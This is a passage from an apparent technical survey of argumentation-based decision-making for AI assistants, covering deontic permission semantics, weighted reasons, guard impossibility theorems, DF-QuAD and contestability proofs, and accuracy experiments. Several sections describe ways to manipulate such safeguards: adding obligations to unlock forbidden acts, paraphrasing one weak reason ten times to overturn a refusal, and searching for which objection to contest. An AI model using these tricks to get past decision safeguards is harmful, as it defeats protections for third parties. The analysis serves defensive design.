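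There are two stable extensions, {O⁺, P⁺, W⁺} and {O⁻, P⁻, W⁻}. A conclusion is sceptically accepted only if every extension contains an argument for it. Each weak permission appears in only one extension, so sceptical stable semantics derives neither.

The result is odd because weak permission was supposed to mean only that no prohibition can be derived. Here none can be derived, yet the permission still does not follow, because an undecided argument can prevent the acceptance of whatever it attacks. O⁺ does not establish a duty to assist, but its attack keeps W⁻ out of the grounded extension.

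Governatori states the theorem for any theory with two applicable rules for opposite obligations. The proof is less rigorous than the example. It concludes that the grounded extension excludes the weak permissions because they have attackers, but an argument with attackers can still be accepted if other arguments defend it. The result holds for conflicts that nothing else in the theory resolves. In the real case, an Italian court resolved the conflict by ruling that maritime law prevailed over the decree, although legal scholars disagreed about the right course of action.

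A programmer could work around the theorem with a program that checks the grounded extension from outside and treats an act as permitted if it finds no prohibition there. That would let the company's assistant release the personnel file, but the other rules in the graph could not use this permission. In the ship's case, the duty to keep clear would still not apply, because its condition is a permission that the graph does not contain. Governatori considers a different wording, under which a ship must keep clear if the obligation to assist does not hold. One can then argue that the ship has to leave even though nothing has established a permission.

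### Should a conflict produce a permission?

Governatori concludes that these semantics cannot properly model reasoning about norms. He and Rotolo then designed a semantics that derives weak permission from a conflict. It rejects an argument for an obligation if all the sub-arguments of an opposing argument are accepted, even if the opposing argument is under attack. It accepts a weak permission once it has rejected every argument for the opposite obligation.

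In the ship's case, the system accepts the facts behind both duties, so O⁺ and O⁻ cause each other's rejection. By the next round, the system has rejected every attacker of W⁺ and W⁻, so it accepts both. The ship may assist or not. Since it is permitted not to assist, it must keep clear, and the crew that stayed has broken a rule.

Governatori and Rotolo offer proofs that their semantics gives a unique result without internal conflicts and accepts everything that grounded semantics accepts. Their definition of the semantics needs correcting before anyone relies on these proofs. One clause accepts an argument for an obligation if all its attackers have been rejected. Read literally, this clause would accept both O⁺ and O⁻, two contradictory duties, in the round after their rejection. Their worked example does not apply the clause this way.

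Governatori and Rotolo's case for the approach does not depend on that detail. If both duties held, the law would punish the crew for either act, although people should not be punished for obeying the law. If only one held, someone must have chosen it without a rule for choosing, and the crew could not have known which one when it acted. Governatori and Rotolo regard this as ad hoc and retroactive lawmaking, and conclude that neither duty holds, so both acts are weakly permitted. The argument applies only within one legal system. If the duties came from two systems, each system could be consistent on its own, and the crew would be unable to obey both.

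The opposing view is that a conflict should support no conclusion, not even a permission. Governatori and Rotolo accept that legal reasoning contains both ambiguity propagation, where doubt about an obligation spreads to everything that depends on it, and ambiguity blocking, where the doubt goes no further than the conflict. Grounded semantics propagates ambiguity, while their own semantics blocks it. They consider the two patterns generally incompatible, and plan to look for a framework that combines them.

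The argument from punishment is less persuasive for an AI assistant. The concern there is protecting people from sanctions they cannot avoid, whereas a wrong permission from an assistant may harm somebody who had no part in the conversation. Users could also exploit a rule that derives permission from conflict. Suppose a prohibition is unopposed until a user adds an equally ranked duty to do the forbidden thing. The prohibition becomes undecided under grounded semantics, but under Governatori and Rotolo's semantics the act becomes weakly permitted, and an assistant told to help unless help is forbidden would go ahead. Designers who adopt their semantics therefore need to strictly control who can add obligations.

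An earlier system, from *A Deontic Argumentation Framework based on Deontic Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Rotolo and Riveret, 2018), has a more limited way to lift a prohibition. It includes rules called defeaters, which can block an obligation but cannot establish one. A designer could use a defeater for an exception that cancels the ban on releasing a file without creating a duty to release it. The system also handles weak permissions, but it does not settle every conflict. When two arguments for opposite conclusions attack each other, the system neither accepts nor rejects either argument, and Governatori and colleagues call both conclusions undetermined.

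### Undecided cases need a default

If the manager's request stays undecided, the designers have to choose a default, as they did for the engineer's test attack. The default could be to release the file, refuse, or ask someone.

The choice of default determines who bears the burden of proof. If the default is to help, anyone who wants the file withheld must establish the prohibition. If the default is to refuse, the manager must defeat the prohibition, and an unresolved objection is enough to stop her. Courts also have to assign this burden, and they do so before the argument starts. In an example from Governatori and Rotolo, a plaintiff who claims that the defendant had a duty of care must justify that duty, while the defendant can succeed by showing that failing to act was weakly permitted.

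"Help unless help is forbidden" sounds as if it had assigned the burden already, but a programmer can implement it in two ways:

- Help unless the graph accepts a prohibition.
- Help only if the graph accepts a permission, strong or weak.

The two versions agree when no rule covers the case, because nothing attacks the weak permission, and they agree when a prohibition wins. They differ when a conflict is unresolved. Under grounded semantics, the assistant then helps in one version but not in the other. The same difference arises for the nurse whose premise has no priority over the distress flag, and for the engineer who wants to test published attack code.

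A simple calculation shows what the designers need to know. Let p be the probability that helping would be wrong, H the cost of wrongly helping and C the cost of wrongly refusing. Helping has the lower expected cost if

pH < (1 − p)C

If wrongly helping is 100 times as bad as wrongly refusing, the assistant should help only when p, the probability that helping is wrong, is below 1/101, or about 1%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. An argument graph of the kind described so far doesn't include p or how bad each mistake is, and "undecided" does not mean that p is 50%.

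Refusing is not always the cautious choice. Whenever one rule requires an act and another forbids it, doing nothing obeys the prohibition and breaks the requirement. If the Sea-Watch 3 does nothing, for example, it follows the decree but disregards maritime law, and people may drown.

Asking is useful if someone can supply what is missing. If the missing fact is whether the complaint is still open, the manager or the personnel department can provide it. If the facts are clear but the rules conflict, someone with authority over the rules has to rank them, as the Italian court did. Some prototypes pass undecided cases to a person. That adds delay and work for reviewers, and the designers still need a default for when nobody replies.

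Publishing the default also lets people contest it. The manager could accept every argument in the graph and still object that the company should not have placed the burden on her.

### Reasons that add up

Some decisions are hard because there are many small reasons on each side. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find a stranger's home address. The account is new, the user will not say why they want the address, and their earlier messages were hostile. Each of these facts may be too weak on its own to defeat the argument for helping, but together they may be a good reason to refuse.

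A Dung graph cannot add up warning signs. Each attack succeeds or fails on its own, so three failed attacks have the same effect as none. A single successful attack defeats an argument, however many other arguments reach the same conclusion. Designers can write a separate rule for three warning signs occurring together, but the number of possible combinations doubles with each new sign.

In *Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation*, Yu, Cai and colleagues (2026) add up the reasons before they draw any attacks between arguments. They formalise a theory by the philosopher Chris Tucker, which gives every reason for an option a justifying weight, which counts towards making that option permissible, and a requiring weight, which counts towards making the alternative impermissible. For instance, avoiding severe burns can justify staying out of a burning building without requiring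 anyone to stay out.

Let J(x, y) be the total justifying weight of the reasons for x when compared with y, and let R(x, y) be their total requiring weight. Each option is an argument in the graph, and the attacks follow from the totals:

y attacks x if J(x, y) < R(y, x)

An option is permitted if no other option attacks it. Yu and colleagues prove that the options permitted by this rule are exactly those permissible in Tucker's theory.

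They illustrate the method with a judge deciding custody of a child. The child has a closer bond with the father, and the mother lives in a better school district. When the parents are compared, the bond has a justifying weight of 7 and a requiring weight of 3, and the school has weights of 6 and 2. Each reason's justifying weight is at least as high as the other's requiring weight (7 against 2, and 6 against 3), so neither option attacks the other, and the judge may choose either parent.

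Shared custody then becomes a third option, supported by the parents' ability to cooperate. That reason has a justifying weight of 1 and a requiring weight of 4. Compared with shared custody, the father's option has a justifying weight of 5 and a requiring weight of 3, and the mother's has 5 and 2. Both parents' options attack shared custody because its justifying weight is less than their requiring weights. Shared custody attacks neither option because its requiring weight is less than their justifying weights. Only the two sole-custody options remain permitted.

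The published example has only one reason for each option, so it does not show weights being added. Suppose the child also wants to live with both parents, and this wish has a justifying weight of 2 and no requiring weight. Alone, it would not be enough against the father's option, which needs 3. Together with cooperation, it gives shared custody a total of 3, which is enough against either parent's option. Shared custody is now permitted, although neither reason would have been enough alone.

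Yu and colleagues choose among permitted options by comparing the options' margins. In the original example, the father's justifying weight exceeds the mother's requiring weight by 5, while the mother's justifying weight exceeds the father's requiring weight by 3, so the judge should choose the father.

This answers the objection, but the person contesting a decision has to dispute numbers as well as arguments. Yu and colleagues call their weights illustrative and did not derive them from a case. The graph of options shows that the father's option attacks shared custody, but not why, so an explanation has to include the reasons and their weights. Adding weights can also count the same thing twice. A new account and a lack of previous conversations are largely one warning sign, and a user should be able to object if the assistant treats them as two. Other systems give each argument a numerical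 strength and calculate how attacks and supports change it.

The method also differs from grounded semantics when option A attacks B and B attacks C. Grounded semantics reinstates C, but Yu and colleagues do not permit it, because it has lost a comparison with an available option. They prove that the two approaches agree if the reasons for an option and their weights stay the same in every comparison, and if all reasons are of one type, such as having more justifying than requiring weight. The custody example does not meet these conditions, since the bond with the father has a weight of 7 in the comparison with the mother and 5 in the comparison with shared custody.

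The type of reason also determines whether dilemmas can occur. If every reason has at least as much justifying weight as requiring weight, two options never attack each other. If every reason has more requiring weight than justifying weight, at least one option in each pair attacks the other, and the attack may be mutual. When the only two options attack each other, neither is permitted. Governatori and Rotolo's semantics, by contrast, permits both sides of a conflict between duties.

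### How hard the calculation is

The choice of semantics also affects how long the calculation takes. The grounded extension can be computed in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the graph. Each round either adds an argument or ends the process, so a graph with n arguments needs at most n + 1 rounds, and each round only checks the attacks.

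Deciding whether to accept an argument is harder under preferred semantics. An argument is credulously accepted if at least one preferred extension contains it. Every admissible set is part of some preferred extension, so it is enough to find one admissible set that contains the argument. A program can check a proposed set quickly, but there may be exponentially many to try. Deciding credulous acceptance is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions can be checked in polynomial time.

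Sceptical acceptance requires an argument to be in every preferred extension. To rule this out, a program has to find a preferred extension without the argument and verify that no larger admissible set contains that extension. The verification is itself a hard search. Deciding sceptical acceptance is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which most computer scientists believe is harder than NP.

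These are worst cases, and many graphs are easy in practice. Worst cases matter more if users can add arguments, because someone could deliberately submit a difficult graph. Grounded semantics avoids that risk but leaves more questions undecided, so the default decides more cases.

All of these results measure difficulty by the size of the finished graph, which can be much larger than the set of rules behind it. For example, an approval process with 30 stages, each of which an applicant can pass by either of two rules, has only 60 rules. But if an applicant meets all the conditions, there are 2³⁰ different arguments for final approval, or more than a billion. Even a fast algorithm for the grounded extension is of little use if a program must first write out a graph of that size. Some software avoids this by working directly with the rules, as deontic defeasible logic does.

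### What no guard can do

Any system that checks an assistant's outputs, with or without an argument graph, faces a more basic limit. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, November 2026) proves a theorem about when such a check can be free of errors. It defines a policy as a set of forbidden outputs. A guard is a program that examines a prompt and an output and always finishes by either blocking the output or passing it. A guard is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and no others.

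The theorem assumes that the language model could produce any finite string of text. Under that assumption, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some program can always determine whether an output is forbidden.

A program that decides the policy can serve as an exact guard. Conversely, an exact guard can be used to decide the policy. To find out whether a particular text is forbidden, one can run the model on every combination of prompt and random choices in turn until it produces that text. The search must end because the model can produce every text. The guard's decision on that prompt and text is then the answer.

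If the policy is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes. If a guard made only finitely many, a programmer could list the corrections, and the corrected guard would decide the policy. In particular, a guard that never lets a forbidden output through must block infinitely many permitted ones.

Some policies that people might want are undecidable. Amer and colleagues prove this for a ban on all programs that would perform a harmful action when run. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem showed that no general method can predict what an arbitrary program will do. A ban on listed phrases is decidable, and so is a ban on programs that perform a harmful action within a fixed number of steps, because the guard can run the program for that many steps.

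The theorem also applies to argument graphs. A program that always finishes building a finite graph from the request and the output, and then computes the grounded extension, can enforce exactly what the graph forbids. But the graph may contain the premise that a piece of code is harmless, and no method can always establish correctly whether that is true for arbitrary code. The resulting mistakes make what the graph forbids differ from what the policy's writers meant to forbid.

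A guard can make infinitely many errors and still err rarely in use, so the theorem does not imply frequent mistakes. Amer and colleagues show that the chance of an error can be as small as one likes. For any probability distribution over outputs, some finite list of texts accounts for nearly all of the probability. A guard that passes only the permitted texts on that list never lets a forbidden output through and rarely blocks a permitted one, though nobody may have a practical way to construct the list.

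The assumption about the model also matters, because real systems limit the length of their outputs. Each limit leaves a finite number of possible texts, so an exact guard exists for that limit. But if the policy is undecidable, no single program can produce the exact guard for every limit.

A low average error rate offers little protection against someone who searches for errors. Suppose a fraction α of uses come from attackers, an attacker gets a forbidden output past the guard with probability σ, and each success causes a loss of at least λ. The expected loss per use is then at least ασλ, even if the guard almost never fails with ordinary users.

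A monitor that can observe and stop every action of a running program can exactly enforce a ban on a specified set of actions. For example, it can block a file deletion when the program attempts it, without having to predict the attempt. Blocking actions this way does not help if the harm lies in the content of a message, because the monitor must then assess the text before delivery.

Amer and colleagues argue that blocking more outputs also has drawbacks, because a blocked output may contain a warning, a remedy or a challenge to a defect in the policy. They recommend that a policy specify which errors are acceptable, at what rate, under what conditions of use and against what kind of attacker, and that it specify who reviews the cases the guard gets wrong.

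## Graded argument strength and the proofs of contestability

In a Dung graph an attack either succeeds or fails, so a designer cannot represent a weak objection that still has some effect. Many systems that combine argumentation with language models therefore use numerical strengths, usually in a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF). A QBAF consists of arguments, attacks, supports and a base score between 0 and 1 for each argument. The base score is the argument's strength before considering its attackers and supporters. A gradual semantics is a formula that turns base scores into final strengths.

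Scoring arguments numerically also lets people dispute how strong an argument is. For example, a user can accept that an objection is relevant and argue only that its score is too high.

### From base scores to a decision

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that judges whether claims are true. A language model writes arguments for and against a claim and gives each argument a base score. The system then calculates the claim's final strength using a gradual semantics called DF-QuAD (discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate) and labels the claim true if that strength is above 0.5.

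DF-QuAD first combines the strengths v₁, …, vₙ of an argument's attackers into one number:

F(v₁, …, vₙ) = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₙ)

If there are no attackers, the number is 0. The same formula combines the supporters. Let vₐ be the result for the attackers, vₛ the result for the supporters, and v₀ the argument's base score. The final strength is:

- v₀, if vₐ = vₛ
- v₀ − v₀(vₐ − vₛ), if vₐ > vₛ
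- v₀ + (1 − v₀)(vₛ − vₐ), if vₛ > vₐ

An argument's strength moves towards 1 if its supporters are stronger, or towards 0 if its attackers are, and the size of the change depends on the gap between them. In a graph without cycles, a program can compute every strength in a single pass, starting with the arguments that have no attackers or supporters and ending with the decision. In a graph with cycles, the strengths may never converge.

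Suppose a user asks an assistant how to open the lock on her front door without a key. The decision to answer has a neutral base score of 0.5. One argument supports it, that she lives there and has lost her key, with a score of 0.8. One argument attacks it, that a burglar could use the same instructions, with a score of 0.9. The attacker is ahead by 0.1, so the final strength is

0.5 − 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.8) = 0.45

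and the assistant refuses. The user objects that burglars usually force doors and seldom pick locks. If a reviewer agrees and lowers the attacker to 0.5, the supporter is ahead by 0.3:

0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.65

The assistant now answers. It would have answered even if the reviewer had lowered the attacker only to 0.79, because with a base score of 0.5 the decision depends only on which side is stronger.

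### Two properties and why DF-QuAD has them

Freedman and colleagues prove that changes like this one move the decision's strength in the right direction. They consider tree-shaped graphs, where exactly one path leads from each argument to the decision. An argument is pro if its path contains an even number of attacks, and con if the number is odd. An argument that attacks one of the decision's attackers is therefore pro.

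Base score contestability means that increasing a pro argument's base score never lowers the decision's final strength, and increasing a con argument's base score never raises that strength. Argument relation contestability means that adding a pro argument never lowers the final strength, and adding a con argument never raises it.

The proof, in the extended version of the paper (2024), follows a change along the path. Raising an argument's base score cannot lower its own final strength. The next argument on the path cannot become weaker if the first supports it, or stronger if the first attacks it. Each attack on the path reverses the direction of the change, so an even number of attacks leaves the direction unchanged. The second property follows from the first because an argument with a strength of 0 has no effect in DF-QuAD, so adding an argument is equivalent to raising its score from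 0.

The user could have relied on the second property instead and left the burglar's score alone. Suppose she attacks the objection by adding the argument that burglars usually force doors, and this argument gets a score of 0.6. The objection falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.36, and the decision rises to 0.72. The advantage over changing a score is that the graph then records her reason, and the next reviewer can examine it.

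The restriction to trees matters because real arguments often count both for and against the same conclusion. Her lack of a key supports the claim that she is locked out, but it may also support a suspicion that the flat isn't hers. If one argument is on both paths, raising its score could help or hurt her. A designer can restore the tree by entering the argument twice, but then anyone who corrects one copy has to find and correct the other.

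### When a correction has no effect

Freedman and colleagues' two properties ensure that a change to the graph doesn't move the output in the wrong direction, but the change may still have no effect. This is a weaker guarantee than their claim that a change "will have a measurable effect on the output".

Suppose the lock graph has a second attacker with a strength of 1. The attackers' combined strength is then 1 whatever the score of the burglary objection, so the decision's strength stays at 0.4 even if the user gets that objection reduced from 0.9 to 0. Strengths can also stay at either end of the scale when the arguments change. If the decision has a base score of 0, its final strength stays at 0 until the supporters outweigh the attackers, so she could strengthen her case considerably and see no change.

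The quadratic energy model is a gradual semantics that avoids some of this by adding strengths up. Let E be the sum of the supporters' strengths minus the sum of the attackers' strengths, and let h(x) = x²/(1 + x²) for positive x and 0 otherwise. The final strength is

v₀ + (1 − v₀)h(E) − v₀h(−E)

In the original lock graph this gives 0.495 before the correction and 0.541 after it, so the decisions are the same as under DF-QuAD. With the additional attacker at 1, removing the burglary objection now raises the strength from 0.226 to 0.481. The user's point therefore has some effect, although the assistant still refuses.

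The extended version states that the quadratic energy model satisfies strict forms of both properties, in which a stronger pro argument always raises the final strength unless that strength is already 1. This exception is too narrow, because a decision with a base score of 0 stays at 0 under this model too, as long as its attackers outweigh its supporters. If every base score in a tree lies strictly between 0 and 1, the strict forms hold under quadratic energy, but they also hold under DF-QuAD, because no factor in its products can then be zero. *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) lists strict monotonicity as an advantage of quadratic energy over DF-QuAD, but a designer can remove most of that advantage by forbidding base scores of 0 and 1. *ARGORA* (2026), a system in which language models argue about a question, excludes both values.

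Even a strict increase may be too small to change a decision, and its size depends on the formula. Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework*, evaluate one small graph in several ways. A claim about AI and employment has a base score of 0.5, an attacker at 0.9 and supporters at 0.1 and 0.2. Its final strength is 0.19 under DF-QuAD, 0.37 under quadratic energy and 0.41 under a third semantics. The claim falls below a threshold of 0.5 under all three, but it would pass a threshold of 0.4 under the third. A person could reasonably contest the choice of formula, which neither property covers.

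### Working back from the desired result

A user who knows which decision she wants may not know what would have to change to produce it. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) treats finding those changes as a search problem. It gives each attack and support an edge weight between 0 and 1, which multiplies the strength passed along that edge. Lowering the weight of the burglary objection would mean that the objection has less bearing on the decision, even if it is entirely true. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) makes the same distinction when scoring arguments, using the base score for an argument's validity and the edge weight for its relation to the argument it targets.

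The search keeps the base scores fixed and looks for weights that give the decision a chosen strength. Yin and colleagues first determine which strengths are attainable. Giving every support a weight of 1 and every attack a weight of 0 produces the highest strength. The lowest comes from giving attacks on the decision a weight of 1 and its supports 0. Elsewhere, supports get 1 and attacks 0, which makes the decision's attackers as strong as possible. Yin and colleagues prove that every value in between is attainable if the strength changes continuously with the weights. In the lock graph under DF-QuAD, the range runs from 0.05 to 0.9.

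The algorithm then increases each weight by a tiny amount, recalculates the decision's strength, and divides the change in strength by the change in weight. With both weights at 1, the result is 0.4 for the support and −0.45 for the attack. The user can see from these results which arrow affects the strength most and whether each arrow raises or lowers it. The algorithm adjusts every weight in proportion to its result, keeps the weights between 0 and 1, and repeats until the strength is within 0.01 of the target. To reach 0.65, it would leave the support's weight at its maximum of 1 and reduce the attack's to about 0.56.

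Yin and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated graphs and reached the target every time, on average in under 1.5 seconds for graphs of up to 100 arguments and in at most 12.5 seconds for denser ones. Every target was the midpoint of the attainable range, so a solution always existed, but a real user may want something unattainable. In their example, a film has a rating of 0.827 and a user wants 0.3, but on their figures no choice of weights can bring the rating below about 0.78. If the range were calculated first, she would at least know that she has to dispute the base scores or add an argument. Yin and colleagues did not test the method with users.

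Kampik, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation*, instead search for changes to base scores that produce a desired ordering, such as "accept the loan" ending up stronger than "reject it". They prefer solutions with a small total change. The search may alter only the base scores of arguments in a designated "mutable" set, and a solution may not exist. If the lock user could dispute only the score of her own argument, that score would have to rise from 0.8 to above 0.9. Their heuristic search often succeeds on small layered graphs, but outside some special cases they cannot guarantee that it finds a solution whenever one exists.

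These methods find which things would have to be different for the decision to change, but they don't show that those things are different. A burglar who wants the instructions can run the same search to learn which objection to argue against.

### Who is right, and what the scores measure

The two contestability properties hold whether or not the challenger is honest. If a burglar persuades the reviewer to lower the objection to 0.5, the strength rises to 0.65, just as it did for the tenant. In Freedman and colleagues' illustration, a user lowers an attacker from 0.9 to 0.5 because its reasoning is fallacious, and the label changes from false to true. We know this was an improvement only because the claim came from a dataset with known answers. Leofante and colleagues say a contestable system must, among other things, assess the challenger's grounds, but neither property requires this.

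The proofs also hold for any base scores. Freedman and colleagues ask a language model how confident it is, from 0% to 100%, that an argument makes a compelling case. *ARGORA* averages a language model's ratings for relevance, evidence and logical soundness. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026), which applies QBAFs to decisions about labels for company data, describes its strengths as comparison scores, not calibrated probabilities. Its formula gives an argument without attackers or supporters a final strength between 0.50 and 0.73, even if the argument's base score was 0. A strength of 0.6 may therefore mean different things in different systems.

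This makes it hard to choose a threshold. A designer who wants the assistant to help only when helping is 99% likely to be right might require a final strength of 0.99, but that would work only if strengths were probabilities. Freedman and colleagues chose 0.5 because it suited true-or-false claims, and did not tune or validate it. In the lock example, the first refusal rested on a difference of 0.1 between two scores, and having a model rate the same arguments again might well reverse the decision. The proofs do not show how accurate such systems are in practice, which has to be measured empirically.

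Someone must still decide who may change the base scores. A user who can set them freely can always get the decision she wants, since lowering every objection's score to 0 formally counts as a valid contestation. This matters more when many decisions share a graph. The system in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* reuses general graphs and lets users change their base scores or add arguments, so one correction can affect future cases. If the tenant's reviewer lowers the burglary objection's score in such a graph, burglars and everyone else who asks about locks also benefit.

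Kampik and colleagues' mutable set could serve as a list of permissions, under which the user could change her own statements but only a reviewer could change the company's objections. A safer arrangement would let anyone add an argument but require someone else to score it. In the reference implementation of *Contestable Agents for Data Governance*, the AI agent that writes an argument also assigns its base score, though the paper suggests that a separate model could do so.

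### Ten copies of one weak reason

Suppose another user asks about a lock, and his earlier messages mention that his former partner has just changed it. This is a serious objection to answering, with a score of 0.85. The only argument for answering is his statement that he lives there, which scores 0.2. Under DF-QuAD, the decision to answer has a strength of 0.175, and the assistant refuses.

Now suppose the language model writes that one reason in ten ways, each with a score of 0.2. The user says it is his flat, he says he is the tenant, he gives the address as his own, and so on. The ten versions have a combined strength of 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.893. This exceeds 0.85, so the decision's strength rises to 0.521 and the assistant answers.

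| Copies of the weak reason | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.175 | 0.351 |
| 5 | 0.411 | 0.511 |
| 9 | 0.508 | 0.737 |
| 10 | 0.521 | 0.785 |

The quadratic energy model does worse, because five copies are already enough to make the assistant answer. Alfano and colleagues propose a variant that divides by the total strength on both sides, which reduces the result for ten copies from 0.785 to 0.589. The assistant still answers, because the variant never changes which side is stronger.

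DF-QuAD's formula for combining strengths has the same form as the probability that at least one of several independent events occurs. Combining statements this way would be reasonable if ten neighbours separately confirmed that the man lived there. But ten paraphrases of his own statement are not independent, and the graph does not record the difference. The contestability properties make this worse by guaranteeing that another paraphrase never weakens his case.

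Merging duplicates before the calculation brings the strength back to 0.175, but someone has to decide what counts as a duplicate. A language model could compare the arguments, but it might miss a clever paraphrase, or merge the neighbours' statements because they use the same words. Users should therefore be able to contest a merger.

A less drastic approach is to reduce the weight of similar arguments without removing them. Amgoud and David (2021), in *A General Setting for Gradual Semantics Dealing with Similarity*, add a step that adjusts the strengths of attackers according to how similar they are. They show that earlier ways of doing this violate some desirable properties, and propose new ones. Their method adjusts only attackers, whereas the lock example needs the same adjustment for supporters. Amgoud, in *Evaluation of Analogical Arguments by Choquet Integral*, argues that a semantics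 should account for redundancy on both sides, and for synergy, where reasons are stronger together than apart.

A designer could also count only the strongest argument on each side. *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation (Technical Report)* (2018) includes a semantics of this kind. Repeating an argument then has no effect, but separate warning signs don't add up either, just as in a Dung graph.

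In DF-QuAD, grouping the copies under one argument does not by itself reduce their combined strength. If one copy supports the decision and the other nine support that copy, the first copy's strength is 0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − 0.8⁹), which is again 0.893. The group also needs an edge weight. With a weight of 0.5, the group can contribute at most 0.5 in total, and the decision's strength falls to 0.298. The designer then has to justify that limit for each group.

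### Objections that no sum can outweigh

For the gravest risks, a designer may want an objection that wins however many reasons support the decision. DF-QuAD can express this with an attacker whose strength is exactly 1. The supporters' combined strength can never exceed 1, so a decision with this attacker and a base score of 0.5 can never have a final strength above 0.5. If unopposed, such an attacker reduces an argument to 0 whatever its base score. A hard constraint is meant to do this, though Alfano and colleagues regard it as a fault.

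However, a hard constraint can fail to block an answer even at a strength of 1. If the decision has a base score of 0.6 and its supporters have a combined strength of 0.9, its final strength is 0.54, and the assistant answers. A single supporter with a strength of 1 cancels the constraint completely and returns the decision to its base score. If that score is 0.5, the result is a refusal under Freedman and colleagues' rule, which requires more than 0.5, but an approval under Han and colleagues' rule, which accepts 0.5. The constraint must also have no attackers of its own. An attack with a strength of only 0.1 reduces it to 0.9, and enough weak supporters of the decision can then outweigh it.

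The quadratic energy model cannot express such a constraint, since six supporters with a strength of 0.2 each outweigh an attacker with a strength of 1. DF-QuAD cannot express it either if the designer excludes scores of 0 and 1, as *ARGORA* does. The designer therefore has to choose between a graph in which every good argument makes some difference and one in which a few objections are final.

Checking hard constraints separately, before any scoring, may be simpler and would prevent an error in a base score from weakening them. A user then cannot contest a constraint within the graph, just as she cannot attack a strict rule in ASPIC+. She can still dispute whether the constraint applies to her case, for instance by showing that the software misread her message, but a reviewer has to settle this before the calculation begins.

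## Experiments on the accuracy of decisions made through argument graphs

Decisions that people can inspect and correct are still poor if they are wrong more often than the model's own answers. In most of the systems that researchers have tested, a language model writes and scores the arguments, and a program applies a fixed semantics to compute the decision. The tests in this section compare that decision with a known answer, but they do not check whether the arguments in the graph are correct.

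### What arguments add to a model's own guess

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* tested this pipeline, under the name ArgLLM, on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. One set covers common misconceptions, one requires several steps of reasoning, and one comes from medical licensing exams. Freedman and colleagues used seven language models, all well behind current ones. In the baselines, the same models labelled each claim true or false, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, or reasoned step by step before answering (chain-of-thought).

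The simplest graphs had one argument for the claim and one against it. A larger version added one argument supporting and one attacking each of those. The claim's starting score was either a neutral 0.5 or the model's confidence in the claim.

If the claim's starting score is neutral, the arguments alone determine the answer. If the model's confidence sets that score at 0.9, the attacking argument must be stronger than the supporting one by at least 0.44 to change the answer. The first column of figures below averages the published accuracies over the 21 combinations of model and dataset. The second shows the accuracies from a separate run of GPT-4o, a larger model, on the medical claims.

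| Method | Seven models, three datasets | GPT-4o, medical claims |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 68% | 85% |
| Direct question | 66% | 85% |
| Stated confidence | 66% | 82% |
| Graph starting from confidence, 2 arguments | 66% | 83% |
| Graph starting from confidence, 6 arguments | 65% | 80% |
| Graph with neutral start, 2 arguments | 60% | 74% |
| Graph with neutral start, 6 arguments | 62% | 76% |

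Freedman and colleagues conclude that ArgLLM performs comparably with chain-of-thought. That is fair for the graphs that start from the model's confidence, but those graphs are about as accurate as the confidence alone, so on average the arguments don't measurably improve accuracy. When the decision is based only on the arguments, accuracy is 5 or 6 points lower than when the model is asked directly, and about 10 points lower with GPT-4o.

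This is a problem for contestability because, in the more accurate version, the most influential number is often a confidence score given without reasons. A user can dispute the score but cannot find out what it is based on.

Better ways of scoring arguments might help, but they have been hard to find. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) found that simply asking the model for a score worked better than considerably more complex methods. *ART* (Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a judge model to compare arguments in pairs, and reports higher accuracy than strong baselines.

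### Arguments from the people in the debate

In November 2026, Han and colleagues published a broader comparison using a recent model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It covers 2,186 yes-or-no questions about how real debates ended, such as whether a reply in an online discussion changed someone's mind, which side won a formal debate, whether the petitioner won in the Supreme Court, and what Wikipedia's editors decided about a disputed page. The model read each debate with the outcome removed.

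DeepSeek got 74.4% right when asked directly, while ArgLLM got 65.7% with its smaller graphs and 64.6% with its larger ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ArgLLM because Han and colleagues ran it with the neutral start, the weaker choice in Freedman and colleagues' tests.

Qnt-Arg, the paper's own method, reached 78.4%. It differs from ArgLLM in where the arguments come from. For each speaker in the debate, the model writes an argument from their point of view, based on what they said. It then writes one argument in support of some speaker's argument and one against. Qnt-Arg also scores an argument's validity separately from its bearing on its target, and it takes the claim's starting score from Perplexity Decider, a decision model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text.

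Han and colleagues removed these features to see what each contributed. Arranged as steps up from ArgLLM, their results are:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ArgLLM, larger graphs | 64.6% |
| Arguments from speakers, neutral start | 72.4% |
| The same, with validity and bearing scored separately | 74.8% |
| The same, starting from the decision model's score | 78.4% |
| *For comparison:* DeepSeek asked directly | 74.4% |
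| DeepSeek with chain-of-thought | 75.6% |
| DeepSeek, majority of five answers | 76.4% |
| Decision model alone | 77.0% |

The largest gain, almost 8 points, comes from building the graph around the speakers' arguments. One plausible reason is that ArgLLM always requires a case on both sides, so the model has to invent an argument even where nobody had a good one. The speakers' arguments are closer to what the audience or the judges heard.

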